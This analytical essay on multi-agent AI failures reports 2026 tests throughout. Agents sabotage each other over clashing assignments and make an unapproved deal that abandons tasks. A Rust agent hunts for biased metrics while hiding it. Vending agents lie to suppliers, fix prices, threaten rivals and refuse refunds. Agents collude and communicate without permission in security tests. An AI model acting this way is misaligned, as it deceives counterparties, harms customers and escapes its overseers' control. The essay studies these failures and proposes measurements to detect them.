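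The agents' goals differed only in the language each was assigned. If all three had been assigned Rust, they would have shared a goal, though they might still have got in each other's way. Giving three employees these assignments would be an ordinary management mistake, but the mistake created opposed interests, and the fighting that followed was conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense.

The agents had a better option than fighting. Suppose an agent's payoff is 1 if the program ends up in its language and 0 otherwise, minus a cost *c* if it has to fight. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that agent *i* wins a fight, and *q*ᵢ its chance of winning a contest with agreed rules. The agent does better with the contest if

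*q*ᵢ > *p*ᵢ − *c*.

Three identical copies should each have about a one-in-three chance of getting their way whether or not they fight, so they all gain by not fighting if a fight would set them back even slightly. The chance of winning a fight may be lower than a third, because agents that keep overwriting each other's work can end up with no working program in any language.

Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to a truce and held a tournament to compare how well the program performed in each language. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it reminded itself in its reasoning not to be seen "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and withdrew, abandoning their assigned tasks because of a deal that no person had approved. In many other truces, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the clash and asked a person to intervene, which left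 the decision with the principal.

The most likely reason the agents fought is that they didn't know about one another's assignments. An agent whose work keeps disappearing sees much the same thing whether another agent is hostile or has different orders. Anthropic found that agents could stop escalating once they recognised that conflicting orders were the cause. It attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to their not considering what the other agents were trying to do. But the researchers compared models, not remedies, so we don't know how much it would have helped to tell each agent about the other two at the start.

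That variant would be worth running because the working test, which changes payoffs and instructions separately, is hard to apply to this experiment. Changing "TypeScript" to "Rust" in an assignment changes both at once. Telling the agents about each other's assignments would change only their information. If that prevented the sabotage, the failure would count as mundane under the working test, even though the agents' goals still conflicted. Reid and colleagues had imagined a similar conflict between a retailer's stock agent and its cash agent, and Anthropic has now produced such a conflict with real agents.

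### Copies that make the same choice

Agents can also harm each other without targeting anyone. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Requesting access more often is a sensible response to a crowded queue, but the queue stops working when every agent does it. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, though it expects the results to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

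Anthropic's agents defected in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma even though they could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their total rewards. Near-copies that reasoned as Hofstadter suggested would have cooperated. These agents may instead have treated the others' choices as fixed, in which case every copy would reach the same selfish answer by the same reasoning. A team of copies, like those in the Berkeley traces, therefore isn't safe from defection merely because its members think alike.

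Anthropic blames the same uniformity for collusion on prices. It gave three to eight sellers the same wholesale cost and told each to maximise its own profit. Sellers with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Those with no direct channel used a public board to match each other's prices to the penny. Matching alone would be weak evidence of collusion, since fierce competition between sellers of the same product also leads to equal prices, close to cost. But the result is consistent with the pricing experiments in which GPT-4 agents kept prices high without exchanging messages.

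### A contest between vending machines

The company Andon Labs tests agents by having them run businesses. In its Vending-Bench tests, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location, so they compete for customers, and they can also make deals with each other.

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 lied and colluded with rivals in the tests. In an exchange that Inc. reported, it told a supplier, played by another language model, that other distributors had quoted $0.50 to $0.80 for a bag of chips, when it had no such quotes. Futurism reported that it formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. Anderson adds that Claude models threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds.

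OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol clearly defected from a pricing agreement with two other models. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article, describes a contest in which Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

The price cut was tempting because it could nearly triple a seller's profit. At $2.15, each seller makes $0.65 a bottle, or about $22 if 100 customers divide equally among the three machines. A seller charging $2.14 makes $64 if all 100 buy from the cheapest machine and it has enough stock. The agreement to keep prices up was collusion against the customers. Breaking it was defection against the other sellers, but it saved customers a cent a bottle. A rule against breaking agreements would therefore protect the cartel as well as honest deals.

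TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and dividing up the products. So ignorance of the law can't explain these proposals, though Opus 5 may have thought that the law mattered less in a simulation.

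#### What happened when Anthropic changed the training

According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Opus 4.7's training included a component on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this component contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour, and left it out of Opus 4.8's training.

Anderson writes that the lying, cartels, threats and refused refunds then disappeared. The tests support most of that claim, though Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, less often than before. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the deceptive or power-seeking conduct seen in earlier models. Anthropic's broader assessment also found much less misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since the two models may differ in other ways. It is still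 good evidence that training affects how an agent pursues profit, because the model's conduct changed a great deal while the goal of the contest stayed the same.

Opus 4.8 also did worse than its predecessors on the vending tests. The missing component had taught business skills as well as resistance to adversaries, so Opus 4.8 may have done worse because it was less skilled at business rather than because it was honest.

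The misconduct reappeared in June. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. It was the only model to propose price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Removing the training component from one model therefore did not prevent misconduct in a later one. Anthropic may have restored some of the earlier training, or another part of Fable 5's training may have had the same effect.

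### Cooperation that nobody authorised

The incidents of July 2026 involved too much cooperation between agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents it meant to keep apart in internal security tests communicated without permission and acted together against outside systems. According to the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents in separate test runs also collaborated without permission. Anderson identifies the agents in the AISI report as instances of Mythos 5.

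Here the agents colluded rather than defected. They shared what they found, and some of OpenAI's agents set aside their own tasks to work for the group. An analyst who searched the logs only for agents that withheld information or exploited other agents would have missed the main problem.

OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began when its agents generalised from being trained to work together. Developers train agents to act as subagents, which take orders from an orchestrator, and according to Anderson, OpenAI thinks this training played an important part in making its agents defer to other agents. Such deference is useful in a team like the clinic's, where the programmer should do what the orchestrator asks, but dangerous when an agent obeys another agent that has no authority over it.

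Anderson would find this explanation fairly reassuring if it accounted for most of the behaviour, but would be more worried if agents had learned from training on hard tasks in general that working together is a good way to earn rewards. Mythos 5, which comes from a different developer, offers a possible comparison. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, and that confirming this would help show how readily different kinds of training produce the behaviour.

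OpenAI's agents also misjudged their own payoffs. Many continued their unauthorised work because they wrongly thought the test would reject the answers they already had, so the extra effort gained them nothing. The scoring rule they believed in would have predicted their behaviour more accurately than the actual rule, which implied that they would stop much earlier.

The table classifies the cases by Hammond and colleagues' definitions of conflict and collusion. In the business contests, each simulated firm counts as a principal.

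| Case | Principals | Do the agents' goals conflict? | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared program, three languages | One | Yes | Conflict |
| Overloaded job queue | One | Partly, since access is limited | Conflict |
| Anthropic's price-setting game | One per seller | Partly | Collusion |
| Arena: lies to suppliers, threats to rivals | One per business | Partly | Conflict |
| Arena: price agreements | One per business | Partly | Collusion |
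| Arena: broken price agreements | One per business | Partly | Conflict, through defection |
| OpenAI's agents | One | No, they had separate tasks | Collusion |
| Mythos 5 instances | One | No, they had the same task | Collusion |

Half of these cases involve only one principal, as the Berkeley systems did, yet they include both conflict and collusion.

### Foreseen risks or correctable faults

Anderson thinks researchers had anticipated all of this. Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that agents might together develop dangerous abilities or goals that none of them has alone. Anderson argues more generally that a group of safe agents isn't necessarily safe. In 2025, for example, a hacking group divided a campaign into tasks that looked harmless individually and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anderson also cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of agents can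 fail to accept correction even when each agent accepts it individually.

Anderson expects the type of failure to depend on the rewards in training. If developers reward a team as a whole, its agents may learn to defer to each other, which makes collusion easier. If they reward each agent for its apparent share of the work, agents have reason to exaggerate their contributions or leave work to others. Agents trained in open competition may learn to threaten and exploit each other. Anderson is applying game theory to training, where a developer chooses the payoffs, rather than to the instructions for a particular job.

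Miscoordination, conflict and collusion cover a large share of the ways a group of agents can fail, so it isn't surprising that the 2026 cases fit these categories. Predicting a particular failure is much harder. The claims about training are more useful because a developer could test them by training copies of one model under different rewards and then putting them in the same contest.

The same cases also support a more mundane reading, in which each began with a correctable fault. Anthropic's agents fought over a program because their assignments clashed, and its vending agents lied partly because of one component of their training. OpenAI had given its agents a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Earlier training had also rewarded some forms of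 cheating. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by exceeding the task's intended limits.

On this reading, developers should check that assignments are compatible, that tasks have solutions and that training doesn't reward cheating. AISI is already adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. These steps take less work than designing institutions for agents with opposed interests, and they are worth taking whatever the underlying cause.

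Correcting the prompts may not be enough. AISI found that agents sometimes behaved the same way even when they had the instructions they needed, so faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation. Some corrections also have drawbacks. Developers train agents to resist adversaries because trusting agents are easy to exploit. Anthropic measured this by having an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. When that scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. A developer who dropped all training of this kind might get a negotiator that is more honest but also believes false quotations.

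The failure in the shared program can be read as both mundane and strategic. A mundane fault created the conflict of interest, and the agents responded by disguising their programs, shutting each other out and bargaining over the rules of a tournament. An engineer who notices the conflict in advance only has to correct a word. If nobody notices, it matters whether the agents can discover the conflict and ask a person to settle it.

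### How common such conduct is

The Berkeley traces provide little evidence of how often agents defect when they would benefit from it, because they almost never would have. The 2026 tests have the opposite limitation. Anthropic gave the three agents incompatible assignments in every run, so its experiment shows how agents behave once their goals clash, but not how often goals clash in practice. The results are therefore consistent with very different rates of sabotage. If one shared project in 1,000 had such a clash, and agents always responded with sabotage, 0.1% of projects would be affected, compared with 5% if one project in 20 had a clash.

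The other settings are just as selective. Vending-Bench rewards an agent only for the money it makes. OpenAI and AISI had relaxed some of the safeguards that public users encounter, to measure what the models could do. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs (about 8%), but cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

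The same model can also behave very differently in another setting. Opus 5 broke 11 truces in the Arena, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls it the company's most aligned model yet on an automated audit of behaviour. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs of the model). A rate per completion isn't directly comparable to a rate per run. If a long job took 1,000 completions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of such an attempt, about 10% of jobs would contain at least one. The share would be smaller if attempts cluster in a few difficult jobs, as they probably do.

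Anderson points out that Vending-Bench Arena is almost the only multi-agent test in the system cards that developers publish with their models. Companies that run many agents could count how often two of them receive incompatible assignments, a figure that is still missing. This evidently happens sometimes, since Anthropic designed its experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

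## Whether better models remove mundane failures and leave strategic ones

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models improve, but they do not expect the same of conflict and collusion. This suggests that game theory will matter more over time, because greater skill would fix mundane failures but leave opposed interests unchanged. The argument depends on both claims, and the evidence for the first is much better.

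### How the mix would shift

Suppose a company's agents fail in 100 of every 1,000 runs, 95 times for mundane reasons and 5 times for strategic ones. A new model then cuts the mundane failures tenfold and has no effect on the strategic ones. Total failures drop to 14.5, and the strategic share rises from 5% to about 34%. If *m* is the number of mundane failures, *s* the number of strategic ones and *k* the factor by which the mundane ones fall, the new share is

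*s* / (*m*/*k* + *s*).

The result depends heavily on what happens to *s*.

| Effect of the new model | Mundane | Strategic | Total | Strategic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Mundane failures fall tenfold | 9.5 | 5 | 14.5 | 34% |
| Mundane fall tenfold, strategic halve | 9.5 | 2.5 | 12 | 21% |
| Both fall tenfold | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5% |
| Mundane fall tenfold, strategic double | 9.5 | 10 | 19.5 | 51% |

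The share of strategic failures can rise even when the agents have only improved. In the second row, the company has 85.5 fewer failures per 1,000 runs and no new ones. The share alone also doesn't show what to fix next. Halving the remaining mundane failures would prevent 4.75 failures per 1,000 runs, while halving the strategic ones would prevent 2.5. The order reverses if a strategic failure does enough extra damage. If each does ten times as much damage as a mundane one, strategic failures account for about a third of the total damage before the improvement and 84% after it. The company may also use better agents more. If it runs them ten times as often, it is back to 95 mundane failures, but now has 50 strategic ones instead of 5.

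All of this assumes tasks stay the same, which they rarely do. ChatDev's agents wrote small games, while agent teams in late 2026 worked on proofs millions of lines long. Harder tasks create new ways to lose information, so the number of mundane failures per run could stay high for years even as models improve quickly.

### Changing the model in the Berkeley teams

Cemri and colleagues ran some of their frameworks on several models. In both ChatDev and MetaGPT, teams using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B failed far less than teams using CodeLlama-7B. Qwen is newer and has more than four times as many parameters, so this mainly shows that a weak model can make a team fail. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are more closely matched, and in MetaGPT, Cemri and colleagues found 39% fewer system design failures with GPT-4o than with Claude. The organisation was the same for both models, so "system design" is a slightly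 misleading name for failures that depend this much on the model.

The choice of framework mattered at least as much as the choice of model. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures of system design and inter-agent misalignment than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models will not be enough to fix every failure in MAST. Their main evidence is that reorganising a team helped when the model stayed the same. This shows that organisation mattered for the models they used, but a much better model might work well even in a badly organised team. The conjecture also leaves room for model improvements to help, because they think agents may need targeted training to work out what other agents need to know, which base models get little practice at. A model with that training would be a better model.

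OpenAI has done something similar by training models alongside other agents. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem together in a few days. If training for teamwork explains this success, miscoordination declines when developers work on it directly, and improving models' general skill may not be enough.

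### Successive Claude models

Anthropic tested how well several of its models work in teams by having 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Agents proposed changes to a shared code base, and the team had to merge them. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both merged few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

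Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their proposals, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. The number of merged proposals alone would have made this look like better teamwork. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on each other's files and merged most of the results. Anthropic also tried assigning roles and appointing one agent as chief executive, and neither made much difference. This is some evidence against the view that organisation matters most, although every version of the game was bad, so we can't tell from the experiment which arrangement produces good software.

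In another test, Anthropic split facts among groups of four agents so that the facts they all had favoured the wrong option. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so discussion led most of the other models' groups confidently to the wrong answer. One agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so even Mythos 5 groups lost about 15 percentage points because agents failed to share facts or to take in what others shared. These failures look mundane because all the agents had the same goal of choosing correctly, and Mythos 5, the newest model in the test, had far fewer of them.

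Greater skill may help less with failures that occur because copies of a model make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at once, and 18 of them created a branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Staggering their start times or assigning names would help, but there is little reason to expect a smarter model's copies to vary more.

### Large teams and formal proofs

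The largest teams of 2026 worked on formal proofs, in which a computer checks every step. Several of Anthropic's early attempts to have dozens of agents formalise Fermat's Last Theorem failed. Anthropic reported in September that the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from a laboratory at Columbia University, adds that the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work. The same kinds of faults appear in the Berkeley traces, which came from much weaker models.

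The team succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent could use the graph to find unproved pieces that were ready to work on, so it didn't have to remember the whole project. The platform also put each proof in its own file, so many agents could work without editing the same text. Tianyi Peng, who designed the platform with colleagues, gave occasional instructions about which theorem to prioritise. The work took 11 days. For this project, a strong model wasn't enough without better organisation, as Cemri and colleagues would have predicted.

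The repeat in November seems to support the opposite view, but the two runs differed in more than the model. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents on a newer model completed the task without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. They used a third as many output tokens as the earlier run, and their proof was a seventh as long. However, they started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof.

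Engineers had also removed some coordination problems in advance. When 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Anthropic gave each agent its own virtual machine and connected them through a database. If two agents try to claim the same task at the same moment, a well-designed database lets only one succeed, which solves the file-pickers' problem without any discussion between agents. The surrounding software also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of how much time was left. Agents in the Berkeley sample often didn't know when to stop, and reminders like these are a simple remedy.

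The lead agent also did a good deal of management. According to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа*, the team had proved three statements after 27 minutes. The lead then set aside 47 that its helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved nearly everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. It assigned about 750 helpers to the hardest statement, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion. These helpers split the statement into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and increasingly created and claimed subtasks without waiting for orders.

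Axiom Math, a company that trains models for mathematics, organised its agents in a similar way to formalise the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages. The main worry was that thousands of definitions written in parallel would contradict each other. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta quotes a staff member saying that the company imposed a hierarchy but let agents find their own tasks. The agents produced about 16 million lines of checked code. An earlier team of 16 agents, described in Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, produced 100,000 lines without active human intervention.

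Formal proof is a nearly ideal task for a team of agents. The proof checker rejects any faulty step, so an agent can't pass bad work to other agents by claiming that it is finished. Faulty checking accounted for nearly a quarter of the failure labels in MAST. The work also divides well into separate parts. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, compared 180 configurations of agents at Google and found that teams did much better than single agents on tasks whose parts can be done in parallel, and worse on tasks where each step depends on the last.

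Results on ordinary software are more modest. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams at building applications, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons. On CooperBench, pairs once scored 20 percentage points below a solo agent, but the gap fell to 5 points with a newer model and better tools.

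Better models seem to reduce mundane failures in teams, especially when the teams also have shared records and a way to check their work. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the models, because developers usually upgrade the tools at the same time. These teams provide almost no evidence about strategic failure, since all the agents on each proof were trying to prove the same theorem.

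### What eight models can show

The most quoted evidence that capability doesn't bring cooperation comes from a company simulated by Yadav and colleagues, in which the sender loses nothing by sharing. They compared each model's output with its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and found a correlation of 0.16 (p = 0.71).

With only eight models, that result leaves the effect of capability very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so capability might help strongly or do considerable harm. If the true correlation were 0.5, a sample of eight models would produce a significant result only about one time in four. A study would need around 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting it.

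Both measures are also imperfect. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, not skill at managing requests from nine colleagues. A model's output in the simulated company depends on asking for information and submitting tasks as well as on sharing information. o3 submitted only 45% of the tasks it had the information to submit, which lowered its score without denying anyone help.

Much of the impression that stronger models cooperate less comes from o3 doing worse than o3-mini. In other pairs of models from the same developer, the stronger one did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more than twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5-mini completed nearly seven times as many as GPT-4.1-mini. The experiment shows that a more capable model can cooperate less well, so capability doesn't guarantee cooperation, but it can't rule out a trend between the two.

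It also doesn't test opposed interests. In the public goods experiments, which did, several reasoning models contributed less than ordinary chat models, but those samples were small too.

### Why capable agents would fight

Theory suggests that greater skill may reduce strategic failures too. Artificial general intelligences (AGIs) are systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, argues that such systems should usually avoid wasteful conflict, because fighting uses up resources they could have divided. If they fight anyway, the cause should be private information, an inability to make binding commitments, or preferences that favour conflict. Economists and political scientists explain strikes and wars in much the same way.

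Suppose the clinic's two suppliers dispute a payment of $100,000, and going to court would cost each of them $10,000. If the booking supplier has a 60% chance of winning, it expects $50,000 from a trial ($60,000 minus costs), and the billing supplier expects $30,000. Any settlement that gives the booking supplier between $50,000 and $70,000 leaves both at least as well off as a trial. More generally, if the first side wins with probability *p* and the two sides' costs are *c*₁ and *c*₂, as fractions of the prize, neither side is worse off settling for any split that gives the first side between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂. Such a range exists whenever fighting costs something, however strongly the two sides disagree about who deserves the money.

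#### Private information

Now suppose that only the booking agent knows how good its records are. It would win 80% of the time with good records and 40% with poor ones. The billing agent thinks good and poor records are equally likely and makes a single offer. The booking agent will refuse anything below $70,000 if its records are good, but will accept $30,000 if they are poor.

If the billing agent offers $70,000, it keeps $30,000 for certain. If it offers $30,000, it keeps $70,000 half the time and goes to court the other half, where it expects $10,000, so it averages $40,000. It therefore makes the low offer, and the suppliers go to court half the time. Neither agent has made a mistake, and a better reasoner in either position would do the same. The booking agent can't prevent this by announcing that its records are good, because an agent with poor records would say the same.

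Better technology could still help, for example by letting a trusted program inspect the records and report only whether they are good. If no such program is available and the records also contain business secrets, the booking agent may prefer a trial to disclosing the records.

#### Commitment

A deal is unreliable if one side can profit by breaking it. In the vending contest, an enforceable penalty of more than about $42 per 100 customers would have removed GPT-5.6 Sol's incentive to undercut the agreed price. Greater intelligence doesn't by itself create such a penalty, though more capable agents might be better at designing contracts or finding someone to enforce them.

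Commitment can also cause fights. Suppose each supplier's agent tries to gain an advantage by committing before the other does, and each binds itself to accept no less than $60,000. The demands then add up to $120,000, and the case goes to court.

#### Preferences

Some agents might also want their rivals to get less. Suppose each agent's payoff is its own money minus α times the other's. Both agents can prefer a settlement to court only if α is below 1. Above that, each would give up a dollar to cost its rival a dollar, and greater skill only makes them better at doing harm. Observed models are probably not that spiteful. When GPT-5-mini gave up one point so that a peer would get five fewer, its choice implied an α above 0.2, which still leaves plenty of room for deals.

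### Fewer fights and steadier cartels

Anthropic's test with three incompatible programming assignments fits the theory fairly well. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, whereas dozens of runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were still unresolved after four.

Anthropic is more cautious. It describes good conduct towards other agents as independent of other capabilities, because Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace. More capable agents can use force faster. I think "independent" is too strong a conclusion from a handful of models, particularly when nearly all the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. But the lockouts do show that an agent can be good at both winning a conflict and ending it, and a truce on the winner's terms may be bad for the other agents' principals.

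The theory predicts that capable agents will avoid outcomes that are wasteful *for them*. Collusion isn't wasteful for the agents involved, so the theory doesn't predict that this strategic failure will decline as models improve. The abilities that prevent pointless fights, such as making credible promises and checking that others keep them, also make it easier to fix prices. Newer models still fix prices, as Fable 5's cartels showed.

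The simple version of the argument assumes that *s* stays constant, which is probably wrong for both conflict and collusion. I expect conflict to fall somewhat as models improve, because some of it comes from poor judgement, and collusion to rise unless training or rules prevent it. A single figure for strategic failures would hide both changes.

### Measurements that would decide the matter

A useful study would give successive models from one developer the same tasks and tools, and count failures per 1,000 runs. Reporting only the share of failures that are strategic would be misleading, since that share can rise while the number of strategic failures falls. Each task would need two versions, one in which the agents share a payoff and one in which their payoffs conflict, with the difficulty and wording otherwise the same.

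| Measurement for each new model | If skill repairs only mundane failures | If skill also prevents conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between a solo agent and a team with a shared payoff | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Extra failures when the payoffs conflict | Stays level or grows | Shrinks |
| Joint payoff lost in fights that a settlement could have avoided | Stays level or grows | Shrinks |

Sellers' markups over the competitive price should be measured separately, because collusion might increase as conflict declines. It would also help to run the conflict tasks with and without a way for agents to verify private facts and sign binding contracts. If conflict disappears only when agents have those tools, then the tools prevented it, and smarter models would keep fighting in a market without them.

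Researchers could do much of this with few runs. If half of the runs with one model end in sabotage and a quarter do with its successor, about 55 runs of each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic already does 120 per model. Detecting the same halving in ordinary use, from 5 strategic failures per 1,000 runs to 2.5, would take about 9,400 runs of each model, and someone would have to judge the cause of every failure. A more practical approach would be to measure how agents behave when their payoffs conflict, and to count separately how often deployed agents are in that position.
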